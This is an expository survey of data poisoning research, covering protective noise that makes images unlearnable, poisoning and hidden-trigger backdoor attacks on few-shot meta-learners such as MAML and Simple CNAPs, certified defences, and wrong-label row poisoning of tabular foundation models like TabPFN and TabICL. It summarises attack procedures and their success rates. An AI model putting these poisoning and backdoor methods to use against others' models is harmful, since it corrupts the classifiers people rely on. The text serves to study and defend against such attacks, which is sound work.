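Fawkes and LowKey protect faces, but an artist or a social media company may want pictures of any kind to look normal but be useless for training a classifier. The owner of the pictures is then the attacker, and whoever trains on them is the victim.

This owner can often alter every picture. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who can only add examples never controls the whole training set. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an ordinary attacker can alter all the data, but the assumption suits an owner who is protecting their own data.

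One common method adds error-minimising noise to the pictures. The owner trains a network and repeatedly adjusts the noise to reduce the network's training loss. The finished noise predicts the label so well that a network trained on the pictures can learn the noise and use almost nothing else in them. Such a network does badly on new pictures without the noise.

Another method pushes each picture towards features of a wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) applied it to photographs of faces and reduced accuracy on the protected people to 8%, about half the accuracy with error-minimising noise.

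Both methods suit supervised learning, in which labels guide the training of the whole network. In contrastive learning, the victim first trains a network without labels. The victim makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different pictures apart. The victim then uses the labels to train a simple classifier on those features. Noise that reveals the label is less useful as a shortcut here, because the network learns its features without labels.

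*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) lets the victim choose either kind of learning. The data owner knows nothing about the architecture, starting weights or training routine, but assumes that the victim's method would perform well on clean data. The owner wants to lower the accuracy of the best method the victim could choose.

### Accuracy under both kinds of learning

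The following table shows the victim's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures, so lower numbers are better for the owner. SimCLR and BYOL are contrastive methods. The last column gives the highest accuracy the victim could get with any of six learning methods.

| Noise in the training pictures | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| Error-minimising, for supervised learning | 18% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
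| Towards a wrong class, for supervised learning | 7% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Made for SimCLR | 94% | 39% | 87% | 94% |
| Half-strength supervised and contrastive noise, added together | 16% | 64% | 92% | 92% |
| Transferable Poisoning | 37% | 35% | 39% | 42% |

Error-minimising noise ruined supervised learning but lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only about two percentage points. Noise made for SimCLR hardly affected supervised learning and didn't transfer well even to BYOL, another self-supervised method. A data owner who guessed the wrong kind of learning would have had almost no protection.

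Adding the two kinds of noise together did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise computed on an unrelated model acts partly like random interference. Their method, Transferable Poisoning, uses a single network with two interchangeable final layers, one for each kind of learning. For each layer in turn, it trains the network and then adjusts the pictures to lower the current loss. The noise therefore has to work with features that both kinds of learning use.

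The contrastive half of the method aims to give versions of the same picture similar features and to spread features out evenly, which are more general goals than copying SimCLR or BYOL. Keeping two separate networks instead of a shared one raised the victim's best accuracy from 42% to 84%.

In exchange for this breadth, the owner gets weaker protection against supervised learning, where accuracy rises from 18% to 37%. The method did better on two collections of more varied photographs, where no learning method got above 5% accuracy on the first or 10% on the second. Changing the victim's architecture made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the best accuracy stayed below 45%.

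But the protection largely disappears if some of the training pictures are clean. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose sharply as soon as the poisoned share fell below 100%. A victim who combines pictures from many sources would easily meet this condition.

The table also leaves out victims who start from pretrained weights, which is common. Their models already have features that work on natural images, so they may not need the shortcut in the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that existing protections become much weaker when the victim loads pretrained early layers and leaves them unchanged. Its explanation is that the noise doesn't resemble natural images, so those layers filter much of it out.

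*When Priors Backfire* (2026) studies the same weakness. Both papers propose noise that works better against pretrained networks, and the second reports that its method works even when the owner computes the noise on a network with random starting weights. These methods work against a wider range of victims again, but researchers developed them only after learning how the earlier protections fail.

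### The trainer moves second

This pattern of failure and repair fits Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' point that a trainer can wait for a better method. They describe a game with many rounds, in which people keep posting newly altered pictures and the trainer keeps collecting them. Once a method defeats the old alterations, the trainer can train on the old pictures and ignore the new ones. Faces change slowly enough for this to work, since a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

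Better protection tools therefore don't restore the protection that earlier ones lost. The first version of Fawkes fooled only the network used to compute its changes to the pictures. A later version fooled a newer network, Celeb1M, every time. But when half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new, Celeb1M misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

A trainer who doesn't want to wait can train on pictures altered with the protection tool itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of half the celebrities in their dataset, then trained a network to recognise each person with or without the alterations. Before this training, the network misidentified protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, it misidentified protected people no more often than anyone else. A separate network learned to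 detect altered pictures almost perfectly.

The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and only one protected person at a time, which may have helped the trainer. On the other hand, all of that person's training pictures were protected. A single unprotected picture greatly weakened the protection, and many people already have unprotected pictures online.

Souly and colleagues note that backdoor attackers also move first, since a developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But a backdoor attacker may need to succeed in only one training run, while the owner of a photograph has to defeat every later training run. A developer may also not know there is a backdoor to look for, whereas anyone could download Fawkes and study it.

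### Can protection last?

Each person's alterations could depend on a secret, so that a trainer couldn't learn to undo them by running the public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this idea but consider its design an open problem. Even a working design wouldn't stop a trainer who waits for a better network.

A more ambitious reply, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), tries to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the altered data. If this worked fully, the choice of learning algorithm would no longer matter. But the Bayes error can't be higher than the error rate of people labelling the same pictures, so noise too faint to confuse people can't rule out a future model that classifies the pictures as accurately as people do.

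The best reply gives up on permanence. *BlurGuard* (2025), which protects pictures from AI editing, says that protection may make misuse harder. That can help if the harm would come soon, or if the pictures will lose their value before a better method defeats the protection. It offers less to someone worried about facial recognition. *BlurGuard* also concedes that a single unprotected copy defeats the protection, and that the wider problem needs governance as well as technical measures.

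Other recent work on editing supports the argument about the order of moves, although editing a picture doesn't always involve training a model on it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that owners typically compute their noise for one editing model, while the person who downloads the picture can clean it and then use a different model. *Copying As Defense* (2026) also expects that protections will need updating as models change.

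*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) provides the broadest evidence. In its eight case studies, six of them on schemes published in 2025, general-purpose image models removed the protective noise. Trainers who wait may therefore benefit from progress in tools unrelated to their learning algorithm.

### Learners that resist a few examples

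Even the trigger attacks would fail against some learners that perform well on clean data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of differentially private training, which adds randomness to limit how much any one record can affect the model, in order to protect the privacy of people in the training data.

In the simplest form of differential privacy, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Changing k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without poison, there is a 1% chance that the trained network will mistake the attacker for the colleague. Five poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most about 1.65%, although five were enough for the attack to succeed in every one of Chen and colleagues' runs. With 57, the factor is about 300, which puts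 the upper bound above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attack.

Strict privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so most developers would need a reason to accept it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's algorithm still assumes that it will learn a new pattern from a handful of consistent examples, as most accurate learners do.

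## Few-shot classifiers whose learning algorithm the attacker also holds

An attacker who plants a trigger often doesn't need to know the victim's learning algorithm. At the other extreme, the attacker and victim can have identical copies of it. This is possible when the learning algorithm is itself a trained model, because anyone who has the model file can run it.

Few-shot classifiers learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples, such as five photographs of a rare skin disease. A developer often first trains a meta-learner on tens of thousands of small practice tasks built from other classes. Each task has a support set of labelled examples that the model adapts to and a query set of examples that it must then classify. The developer adjusts the meta-learner's parameters until adapting to a support set tends to give accurate predictions on the query set. A user can then supply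 a support set with classes that never appeared in the practice tasks.

The attacker alters the user's support set but not the developer's training. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a user who downloads a few images of each class from the internet, so an outsider could supply some of them.

### Learning as a fixed function

Call the support set D, the meta-learner g and the classifier f. The meta-learner turns the support set into parameters for the classifier,

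ψ = g(D),

and the classifier then gives a query image x the label f(x, ψ). An attacker who has g and f can compute ψ for any poisoned support set, and the victim will get the same ψ from the same images.

The simplest example is a prototypical network, which applies the nearest-centroid rule to features. g runs the support images through a fixed feature extractor and averages the features of each class, so ψ is a list of averages. On the number line, an attacker who knew that the victim used centroids could place a poison at −12. Against a prototypical network, the attacker needs a copy of the extractor to find an image whose features lie in the equivalent place.

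Simple CNAPs also adjusts the extractor to each task. A second network, the adaptation network, takes the whole support set as input and produces a scale ζ and a shift β for each channel of the extractor's layers. A value v in that channel becomes ζv + β, so with a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1, a value of 4 becomes 3. The model then averages the features of each class as before. Researchers call such learners amortised, because the developer does the computationally heavy learning in advance and a new task needs no further training.

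MAML, probably the best-known meta-learner, works differently. Its meta-learned parameters θ are starting weights, and the user adapts them to the support set by ordinary gradient descent:

φ₁ = θ − α∇L(θ)

φ₂ = φ₁ − α∇L(φ₁)

and so on for m steps, where L is the loss on the support set and α is the step size. An attacker who has only θ doesn't yet have the whole learning algorithm.

Suppose the model has one weight φ, which starts at 0, and the support set has one example x with loss ½(φ − x)². Each gradient step moves the weight a fraction α of the remaining distance to x. With α = 0.1, the weight reaches 0.1x after one step and about 0.65x after ten. An attacker who wants the weight above 3 and expects ten steps could set x to 5, which gives about 3.3. If the victim takes only one step, the weight only reaches 0.5 and the attack fails.

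The attacker therefore has to match different things for different learners:

| Learner | How it adapts to the support set | What the attacker has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | Averages the features of each class | Feature extractor |
| Simple CNAPs | Rescales the extractor's values, then averages features | Feature extractor and adaptation network |
| MAML | Takes m gradient steps from θ | Starting weights, loss, step size and number of steps |
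| Pretrained extractor with a new final layer | Trains the final layer | Extractor, loss, optimiser, settings and any random choices |

### Poisoning MAML

*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker everything in the table, including MAML's step size and number of steps. The attacker looks for small changes to the support images that make the adapted classifier as inaccurate as possible. A real attacker wouldn't have the images the victim will later classify, so Xu and colleagues measure inaccuracy on the clean support images instead.

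The attacker runs the adaptation, computes the loss, and differentiates back through every adaptation step to the pixels. Differentiating through an ordinary training run works the same way, but the run here has at most ten steps and 25 images. The attacker can also choose which images to alter by greedy search, trying each image in turn, keeping the one that does the most damage, and then looking for the best image to add to it.

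The experiments used mini-ImageNet, which has small images from 100 of ImageNet's classes. Each task had five classes with five support images per class, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. This table gives the accuracy on new images.

| Support images altered | 1 adaptation step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
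| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10, with random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

Ten altered images were enough to make the classifier nearly useless, since random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Xu and colleagues also adapted networks from random starting weights and got accuracies of 23–28%, so the poison had in effect cancelled all the model's gains from meta-learning. These figures cover only tasks on which MAML scored above 55% before the attack.

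The attack weakened as the victim took more steps. The attacker always knew the number of steps in advance, so the table doesn't show how a wrong guess would affect the attack.

Other experiments targeted a single class. Altering all five of its support images cut MAML's accuracy on that class to around 10%. An attacker could also lower accuracy on one class by altering another's images, such as changing pictures of dogs so that the model failed to recognise cats. This worked best when MAML took one step. It hardly worked on prototypical networks, probably because each class's average depends only on that class's own images.

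### A joint attack and a cheap alternative

Two years later, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) attacked Simple CNAPs in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*. They say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers, but this overlooks the work on MAML.

Let x and y be the support images and their labels, and x* and y* a separate set of labelled images that the attacker has collected, called the seed query set. The attacker looks for the changes δ that maximise

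ℓ(f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*),

where ℓ is the classification loss and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. To compute the changes, the attacker:

1. Adds random noise, within the limit, to the images they control.
2. Runs the whole support set through g and classifies the seed query set with the result.
3. Differentiates back through f and g, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
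4. Cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and returns to the second step.

After 100 rounds, the attacker has a set of images optimised only for their combined effect on the classifier, so the model may respond normally to each one on its own.

Oldewage and colleagues compare this with the swap attack, which takes much less computation. The attacker first lets the model adapt to a clean support set and holds the resulting classifier fixed. They then alter other images, one by one, until that classifier misclassifies them, as in an ordinary test-time attack, and put these images into the support set with their correct labels. The swap attack never differentiates through g and does not measure how the images will change the victim's final classifier.

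In the first experiments, the attacker had the victim's own model and could alter 20% of the support images by up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 out of 255. The largest support sets had 500 images. The table shows accuracy on images the attacker had not used to compute the poison.

| Images | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
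| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Quick sketches | 74.1% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

With a shared model, the joint attack was far stronger than the swap attack on every collection. The drawings and digits were the most resistant, but the joint attack still did at least twice as much damage to them as the swap attack. The joint attack overfit somewhat to the attacker's own images. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 1.6% of the seed query set correctly, compared with 13.5% of new images.

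### A slightly different meta-learner

Oldewage and colleagues then tested victims whose models differed slightly from the attacker's. The attacker still computed the poison on Simple CNAPs with a ResNet-18 extractor. One victim used the same extractor with its adaptation layers turned off. A second used a ResNet-18 without adaptation layers, trained separately on the same data under similar conditions.

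The attacker now poisoned half of the support set and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, or about 77 out of 255. That is nearly ten times the limit in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. Oldewage and colleagues call such changes mostly imperceptible, which seems to understate how visible they are.

The victims had different accuracies before the attack, so it is fairer to compare relative drops. If accuracy falls from 54.5% to 3.6%, for example, the relative drop is (54.5 − 3.6) / 54.5, or about 93%. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

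| Victim's model | Accuracy before | After joint attack | After swap attack | Relative drop, joint | Relative drop, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 93% | 88% |
| Same extractor, adaptation layers off | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% | 35% | 44% |
| Different extractor, no adaptation layers | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 28% | 25% |

In the second row, the attacker still had every weight of the victim's extractor, but turning off the layers that adapt it to the task removed most of the damage. The attacker therefore needs the complete function from support set to classifier, in the configuration that the victim uses.

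The joint attack also lost its advantage over the swap attack. With the adaptation layers off, the swap attack did more damage, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two accuracies don't overlap. With the different extractor, the two attacks did about the same damage. An attacker who isn't sure of having the victim's meta-learner gains little or nothing from the joint attack's extra computation.

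Clean images in the support set seem to explain much of the failure. When the attacker altered every support image, the relative drop was still 91% with the adaptation layers off and 74% with the different extractor. The swap attack caused drops of 92% and 77%. A victim who takes a whole support set from one source could be vulnerable even to an attacker with the wrong meta-learner, at least if nobody notices the large changes to the images.

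### Attempts to make the poison transfer

Oldewage and colleagues suspected that the attack transferred poorly because the victim's model had different boundaries between classes, or because the attack overfit to the surrogate or to the rest of the support set. They tried four remedies.

The first brings the surrogate's boundaries closer to the victim's. The attacker labels the clean support images with the victim's model, then gives the surrogate these labels in place of the true ones. If the victim's model classifies one of the dog pictures as a cat, the surrogate learns to classify it as a cat too.

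In a second remedy, the attacker varies the clean images in the support set while computing the poison, so that the poison depends less on any particular images. In a third, the attacker randomly turns off some of the surrogate's adaptation layers during the computation, a version of dropout. This table gives the relative drop in accuracy for the victim with the different extractor.

| Remedy | Joint attack | Swap attack |
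|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 25% |
| Relabelling with the victim's predictions | 56% | 51% |
| Changing the clean images, 50% poisoned | 27% | 25% |
| Changing the clean images, 20% poisoned | 6% | 12% |
| Turning off random adaptation layers | 31% | 20% |

Relabelling doubled the damage from both attacks. The victim's accuracy was 19.2% under the joint attack and 21.4% under the swap attack, a difference that Oldewage and colleagues do not count as significant. The other two remedies had little effect on the joint attack or made it worse.

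The fourth remedy starts with an ordinary test-time attack and switches to the joint attack halfway through, which is meant to produce changes that depend less on the extractor. On ImageNet, this lowered the accuracy of a victim with a different extractor from 43.6% to 36.4%. The unmodified joint attack lowered it to 36.1%, and the swap attack to 32.2%.

Relabelling requires some access to the victim's model. A few-shot classifier can't label anything until someone gives it a support set, so the attacker has to submit the clean support set, or wait for the victim to do so, and then collect predictions. A customer of the same service could do this easily, but an outsider who only posts pictures on a website could not.

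None of the four remedies computes the poison on several separately trained meta-learners. Using more surrogates helped considerably in the experiments on ordinary transfer learning, and MetaPoison didn't work without multiple surrogates. Dropout is a weak substitute because every variant still uses the same extractor. These results show that a poison computed on one meta-learner transfers badly, but an attacker with several meta-learners might do better.

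### Triggers with only a few examples

Backdoor attacks usually need much less knowledge of the victim's training, but few-shot learning makes them harder. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) first tested existing attacks, some of which add a pattern to a few support images and change their labels. With so few images, the model tended to learn either the trigger or the real classes, but not both.

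Their own attack assumes that the attacker knows which few-shot method the victim uses and has the same pretrained model. The attacker first designs a small patch that shifts an image's features as far as possible. The attacker then alters the target class's support images, by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel, so that their features resemble those of images with the patch, and moves the features of the other classes away from those of images with the patch. No support image visibly contains the patch, and every label stays correct.

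The following table gives the success rates on mini-ImageNet with five classes and five support images per class. Baseline++ trains a new final layer on a pretrained feature extractor.

| Attack | Uses the victim's extractor | Baseline++ | MAML | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal errors) | – | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| Visible patch | No | 36% | 50% | 21% |
| Blended pattern | No | 52% | 66% | 21% |
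| Fake reflection | No | 70% | 50% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | Yes | 89% | 81% | 60% |

The three simpler attacks had almost no effect on the prototypical network, much as a trigger that moved the input only slightly failed against nearest-centroid in the two-feature version of the number line. The extractor was trained on ordinary photographs, so a patch may barely change the features it extracts, and a prototypical network never retrains the extractor to respond to the patch. An attacker with a copy of the extractor can search for a patch that does change those features.

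Part of the improvement may instead come from Liu and colleagues letting their attacker alter every support image. Their attack also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, from 71% to 66% for Baseline++. They leave open how to plant such a backdoor without knowing the model.

### What sharing the parameters removes

If the victim uses an amortised learner and the attacker has the exact model, the attacker doesn't have to guess the architecture, loss, optimiser, starting weights or order of the training data. These choices mattered when the developer trained the meta-learner, but their effects are now fixed in the model file.

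The attack still relies on an assumption about the learning algorithm, because the attacker must have the meta-learner file. The experiment with the adaptation layers shows how strictly this assumption must hold. With MAML, the attacker also needs the right adaptation settings. Whether getting the file is easier than guessing how the victim trains depends on how the victim obtained the meta-learner.

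An attacker can easily meet this requirement when the weights are public and they know which ones the victim uses. Liu and colleagues note that some trusted organisations publish pretrained models. The image models in Wang and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, are examples. An insider at the victim's company could have the weights even if they are private. An attacker who knows only that the victim uses some public model has to guess which one, but can download and test each candidate.

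An attacker cannot download the model behind a closed service. Oldewage and colleagues have this case in mind when they write that an attacker will rarely have access to the model's internal workings, which they think prevents the joint attack from being used in real life. Their conclusion is reasonable for closed services but too broad for few-shot learning in general, because many users build on downloaded models.

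As with Google Cloud AutoML, an attacker can still become a customer and test poisons by trial and error. Each trial on AutoML requires a full training run, but few-shot adaptation is much faster. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fitting a prototypical classifier on CLIP's features took about nine milliseconds.

Trials don't directly supply the gradients that the joint attack uses. An 84 × 84 colour image has 21,168 values, so estimating one gradient by nudging each value in turn would take more than 21,000 queries, although random search could need fewer. Some services reveal more than labels. Wang and colleagues also built few-shot text classifiers on services from Google and OpenAI that return the feature vector of any text. An attacker who rents the same service can check whether a poison's features are close to the target's.

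*Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (November 2026) describes an attack that relies entirely on queries. The victim is a model that infers an image-processing task from a few examples of inputs and outputs. The attacker queries it with their own examples and sees only the results. According to the paper, a surrogate that transfers is difficult to build because these models differ in the tasks, examples and kinds of image they support. The attack alters the image to be processed and leaves the examples alone, so it shows that queries can replace a surrogate in a related problem, but not that they are enough to poison a support set.

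### How much of the support set the attacker must know

To compute ψ = g(D), the attacker needs D as well as g, but may not know which other images the victim will collect, or even which other classes.

*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who has the victim's model and supplies all five support images of one class. The attacker drew the other four classes at random in every round of computing the poison. The poisoned images then worked very reliably in new tasks with other classes. An attacker who has a shared meta-learner can therefore prepare a poisoned "cat" set once and leave it for anyone who uses that model to recognise cats.

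The images themselves mattered more, since the success rate fell when the attacker copied the changes onto new pictures of the class. The models in these tests compare a query with each class's support images using a learned measure of similarity. Simple CNAPs, whose adaptation network processes all the support images together, might depend more on the other classes.

### Keeping the meta-learner private

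A meta-learner's parameters can act much like a cipher's secret key, which most learning algorithms lack. A developer could train private parameters, and the transfer experiments suggest that even a small difference from the attacker's copy would limit the damage. Replacing the extractor and dropping the adaptation layers reduced the damage from 93% to 28%.

Keeping the model file secret would give only weak protection, though. A low-effort swap attack designed on a different model still removed a quarter or more of the victim's accuracy, and relabelling with the victim's predictions doubled the damage. A defence that works even when the attacker has the file would be more useful, and researchers have tried several meant to do this.

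The developer can prepare the meta-learner for attacks by exposing it to them during training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, Oldewage and colleagues report that a form of this adversarial training made the model significantly more robust to both altered support images and altered queries.

The user can also check the support set before adapting to it. Tan and colleagues found that poisoned images of a class are unusually useful for classifying one another. When they used four of a class's support images to classify the fifth with a prototypical network, the network was correct 68% of the time on clean mini-ImageNet images and at least 99% of the time on poisoned ones. This effect depends on tiny pixel details, so their detector passes the four images through a filter, such as a network trained to reproduce images, and measures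 how much the model's output for the fifth changes.

Given one poisoned and one clean set, the best version of the detector gave the poisoned set the higher score 94–99.9% of the time, depending on the model, images and attack. It did worse when only one of the five images was poisoned. The attackers did not try to evade the detector, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

### Guarantees for small support sets

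Wang and colleagues' proof for their method, FCert, holds against an attacker who knows the clean support set, the classification method, its settings and every weight of the feature extractor. FCert measures the distance from the query's features to those of every support image in each class. For each class, it then discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It chooses the class with the smallest average.

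Suppose a query shows a dog, each class has five support images, and FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances for each class, leaving only the middle one. The distances to the dog images are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 2.2, and those to the cat images are 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The middle distances are 1.5 for dog and 5 for cat, so FCert classifies the query as "dog".

The worst an attacker who controls two images in each class can do is make the two closest dogs very distant and the two most distant cats very close. The middle values become 2.2 for dogs and 4 for cats, so the answer is still "dog". With three poisoned dogs, the attacker could make the middle value as large as they want, so the guarantee holds only if fewer than half of a class's images are poisoned.

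*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to models such as CLIP, which can also compare an image with a written label. The extended method, LeFCert, combines an image's distances to the support images with its distance to the class's name. An attacker who alters pictures of dogs can't change the word "dog", so the name stays a fixed point of comparison.

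The tests used tasks with five classes and ten support images per class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no permitted poison could change the answer. On small photographs from CIFAR-100, with three poisoned images in the support set, LeFCert reached a certified accuracy of 96%, compared with 72% for FCert, though each figure comes from only 50 test images. In a larger test with four poisoned images, LeFCert reached 90% and FCert 37%.

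With five poisoned images, both methods had a certified accuracy of zero, because the attacker could put all five in one class and control half of it. A variant of LeFCert can handle more poisoned images if each differs only slightly from the original. With seven, it certified 48% of test images from a subset of ImageNet. But it has to clean many noisy copies of every image with an image-generating model and average over them, so ten tasks took about an hour, compared with five seconds for the standard version.

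Both guarantees require an extractor that the support set cannot change. In FCert, a poisoned image affects only its own distance to the query, so discarding a few distances limits the harm. In Simple CNAPs, every support image influences the scales and shifts inside the extractor, so one poisoned image can change the distances to all the others. The proofs therefore do not cover this kind of learner, which the joint attack damaged so much.

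## Tabular foundation models with published weights

Tabular foundation models work on tables in the same way that amortised few-shot classifiers work on images. The user supplies a new row and a context, which is a set of rows with known labels, and the model predicts the new row's label. For example, a bank might supply 2,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", along with a new application. The model learns the task from this input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

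TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers pretrained them on many synthetic tables.

### Classifying a row in one pass

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, describes how recent versions of TabICL and TabPFN work. Each model first turns every row into a vector, which for context rows also contains the label. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in TabICL and 24 in TabPFN, that update each row's vector with information from the context rows.

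The models differ in the last step. TabICL feeds the new row's vector to a small neural network, which outputs the probability of each label. TabPFN gives every context row j a weight aⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and lets the rows vote:

probability of label B = sum of aⱼ over the context rows labelled B.

Suppose the context has three rows, labelled A, A and B, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. B gets a probability of 0.3, so the model predicts A. If an attacker relabels the first row as B and the weights stay the same, B gets 0.8. In practice the weights would change too, because they depend on vectors that contain the labels.

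As with amortised few-shot classifiers, an attacker who has the model file has most of the learning algorithm and doesn't have to guess at a training run or its random choices. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports that each model always made the same predictions when given the same input twice.

### What the attacker still lacks

As with a support set, the attacker may not know the rest of the victim's context, which can also change whenever someone adds a row.

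The attacker may not know the preprocessing either. By default, both models average the predictions of eight ensemble members, each with its own preprocessing, column order and class numbering. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling the columns changed about 2% of the predicted labels in TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2. That is a small effect for ordinary rows, but a poison tuned to one column order might be more sensitive.

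An attacker can also assume the wrong version. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) appeared in May, and *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) presented the next version in September. Nassiri and colleagues specified the exact model file in their code because updating the software package can change the default model. A victim who doesn't do this may switch models without noticing, which would leave the attacker with an outdated copy.

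### Copies of a row with the wrong label

Alparslan tested an attack that needs none of this information. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular row, the target, and knows its feature values, perhaps because the attacker will submit it. The attacker can write to the table that supplies the context, and replaces one to five randomly chosen context rows with copies of the target's feature values, labeled incorrectly.

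The experiment used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features. The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows. Alparslan chose 1,480 targets and, for each model, counted only those it classified correctly before the attack, which left about 1,300 each for TabICL and TabPFN. As a control, Alparslan repeated every attack with correctly labeled copies.

One wrong-label copy flipped 53% of these predictions in TabICL and 65% in TabPFN, averaged over the datasets. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%. Right-label copies flipped only one prediction in the whole experiment, so the wrong label caused the flips, not the duplication itself. Right-label copies also corrected most of the predictions that were initially wrong.

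On other rows, the attack changed the models' area under the ROC curve by at most 0.001 on average, so a victim who monitors only overall performance would not notice it.

Genuine duplicates strongly protected targets. A single poison row did not flip the prediction for any of the 17 targets that already had at least one exact copy with the true label in the context.

### The same poison under other learners

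Alparslan also trained three ordinary classifiers on the same poisoned rows. One of them, CatBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows the share of correct predictions that became wrong.

| Wrong-label copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
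| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Although the attacker needed no knowledge of the learner, whether one copy was enough depended largely on the learner. In the number line example, too, a copy of the target caused a misclassification with one-nearest-neighbour but not with nearest-centroid.

The random forest's result follows from how it samples the data. Each tree trains on rows drawn at random with replacement, and a given row appears in about 63% of these samples. The trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one class, so every tree trained on the copy, usually a majority, gives the target the copy's label. Logistic regression has one weight per feature and must fit all the rows at once, so one extra row typically changed its predicted probability by only 0.003.

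CatBoost's average is close to TabICL's, but it was vulnerable on different datasets. On the wilt dataset, one copy flipped 73% of CatBoost's predictions, none of TabICL's and 2% of TabPFN's. On phoneme, it flipped 23% for CatBoost and 98% for both foundation models. Alparslan leaves open why the averages are similar.

The two foundation models were mostly vulnerable on the same datasets, with some large exceptions. On puma8NH, three copies flipped all of TabPFN's predictions but only 12% of TabICL's.

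An attacker who doesn't know the learner can use more copies. Three copies were enough to fool every learner except logistic regression, which even five rarely fooled. The datasets may not be typical, because Alparslan chose ones on which both foundation models did well. The ordinary classifiers ran at their default settings, and stronger regularisation might have made them harder to fool.

Triggers also work when planted in the context. Nassiri and colleagues used 2,000 rows of context to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. They set a few features to an extreme value in ten of these rows and labelled the rows harmless. When malicious traffic carried the same extreme values, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classified it as harmless 96–100% of the time. Their XGBoost classifier, another series of decision trees, never did, but they had trained it on clean data, so the result doesn't show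 how well it resists such a trigger.

Nassiri and colleagues tested a more restricted attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class did not consistently reduce accuracy.

### Two routes to a flipped prediction

Biloš and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces most of TabICLv2's predictions. The rule averages the final vectors of each class's context rows and gives the new row the class with the nearest average. One copy was often enough to flip TabICL's prediction, although in a prototypical network, which this rule resembles, one bad row among a thousand would barely move an average.

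Alparslan's measurements show that the attack worked by moving the target's own vector, while the class averages hardly moved. In flipped predictions, one copy turned the target's vector roughly 40 degrees towards the average of the wrong class. Of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target, only about one had the wrong label before the attack, compared with about 21 afterwards.

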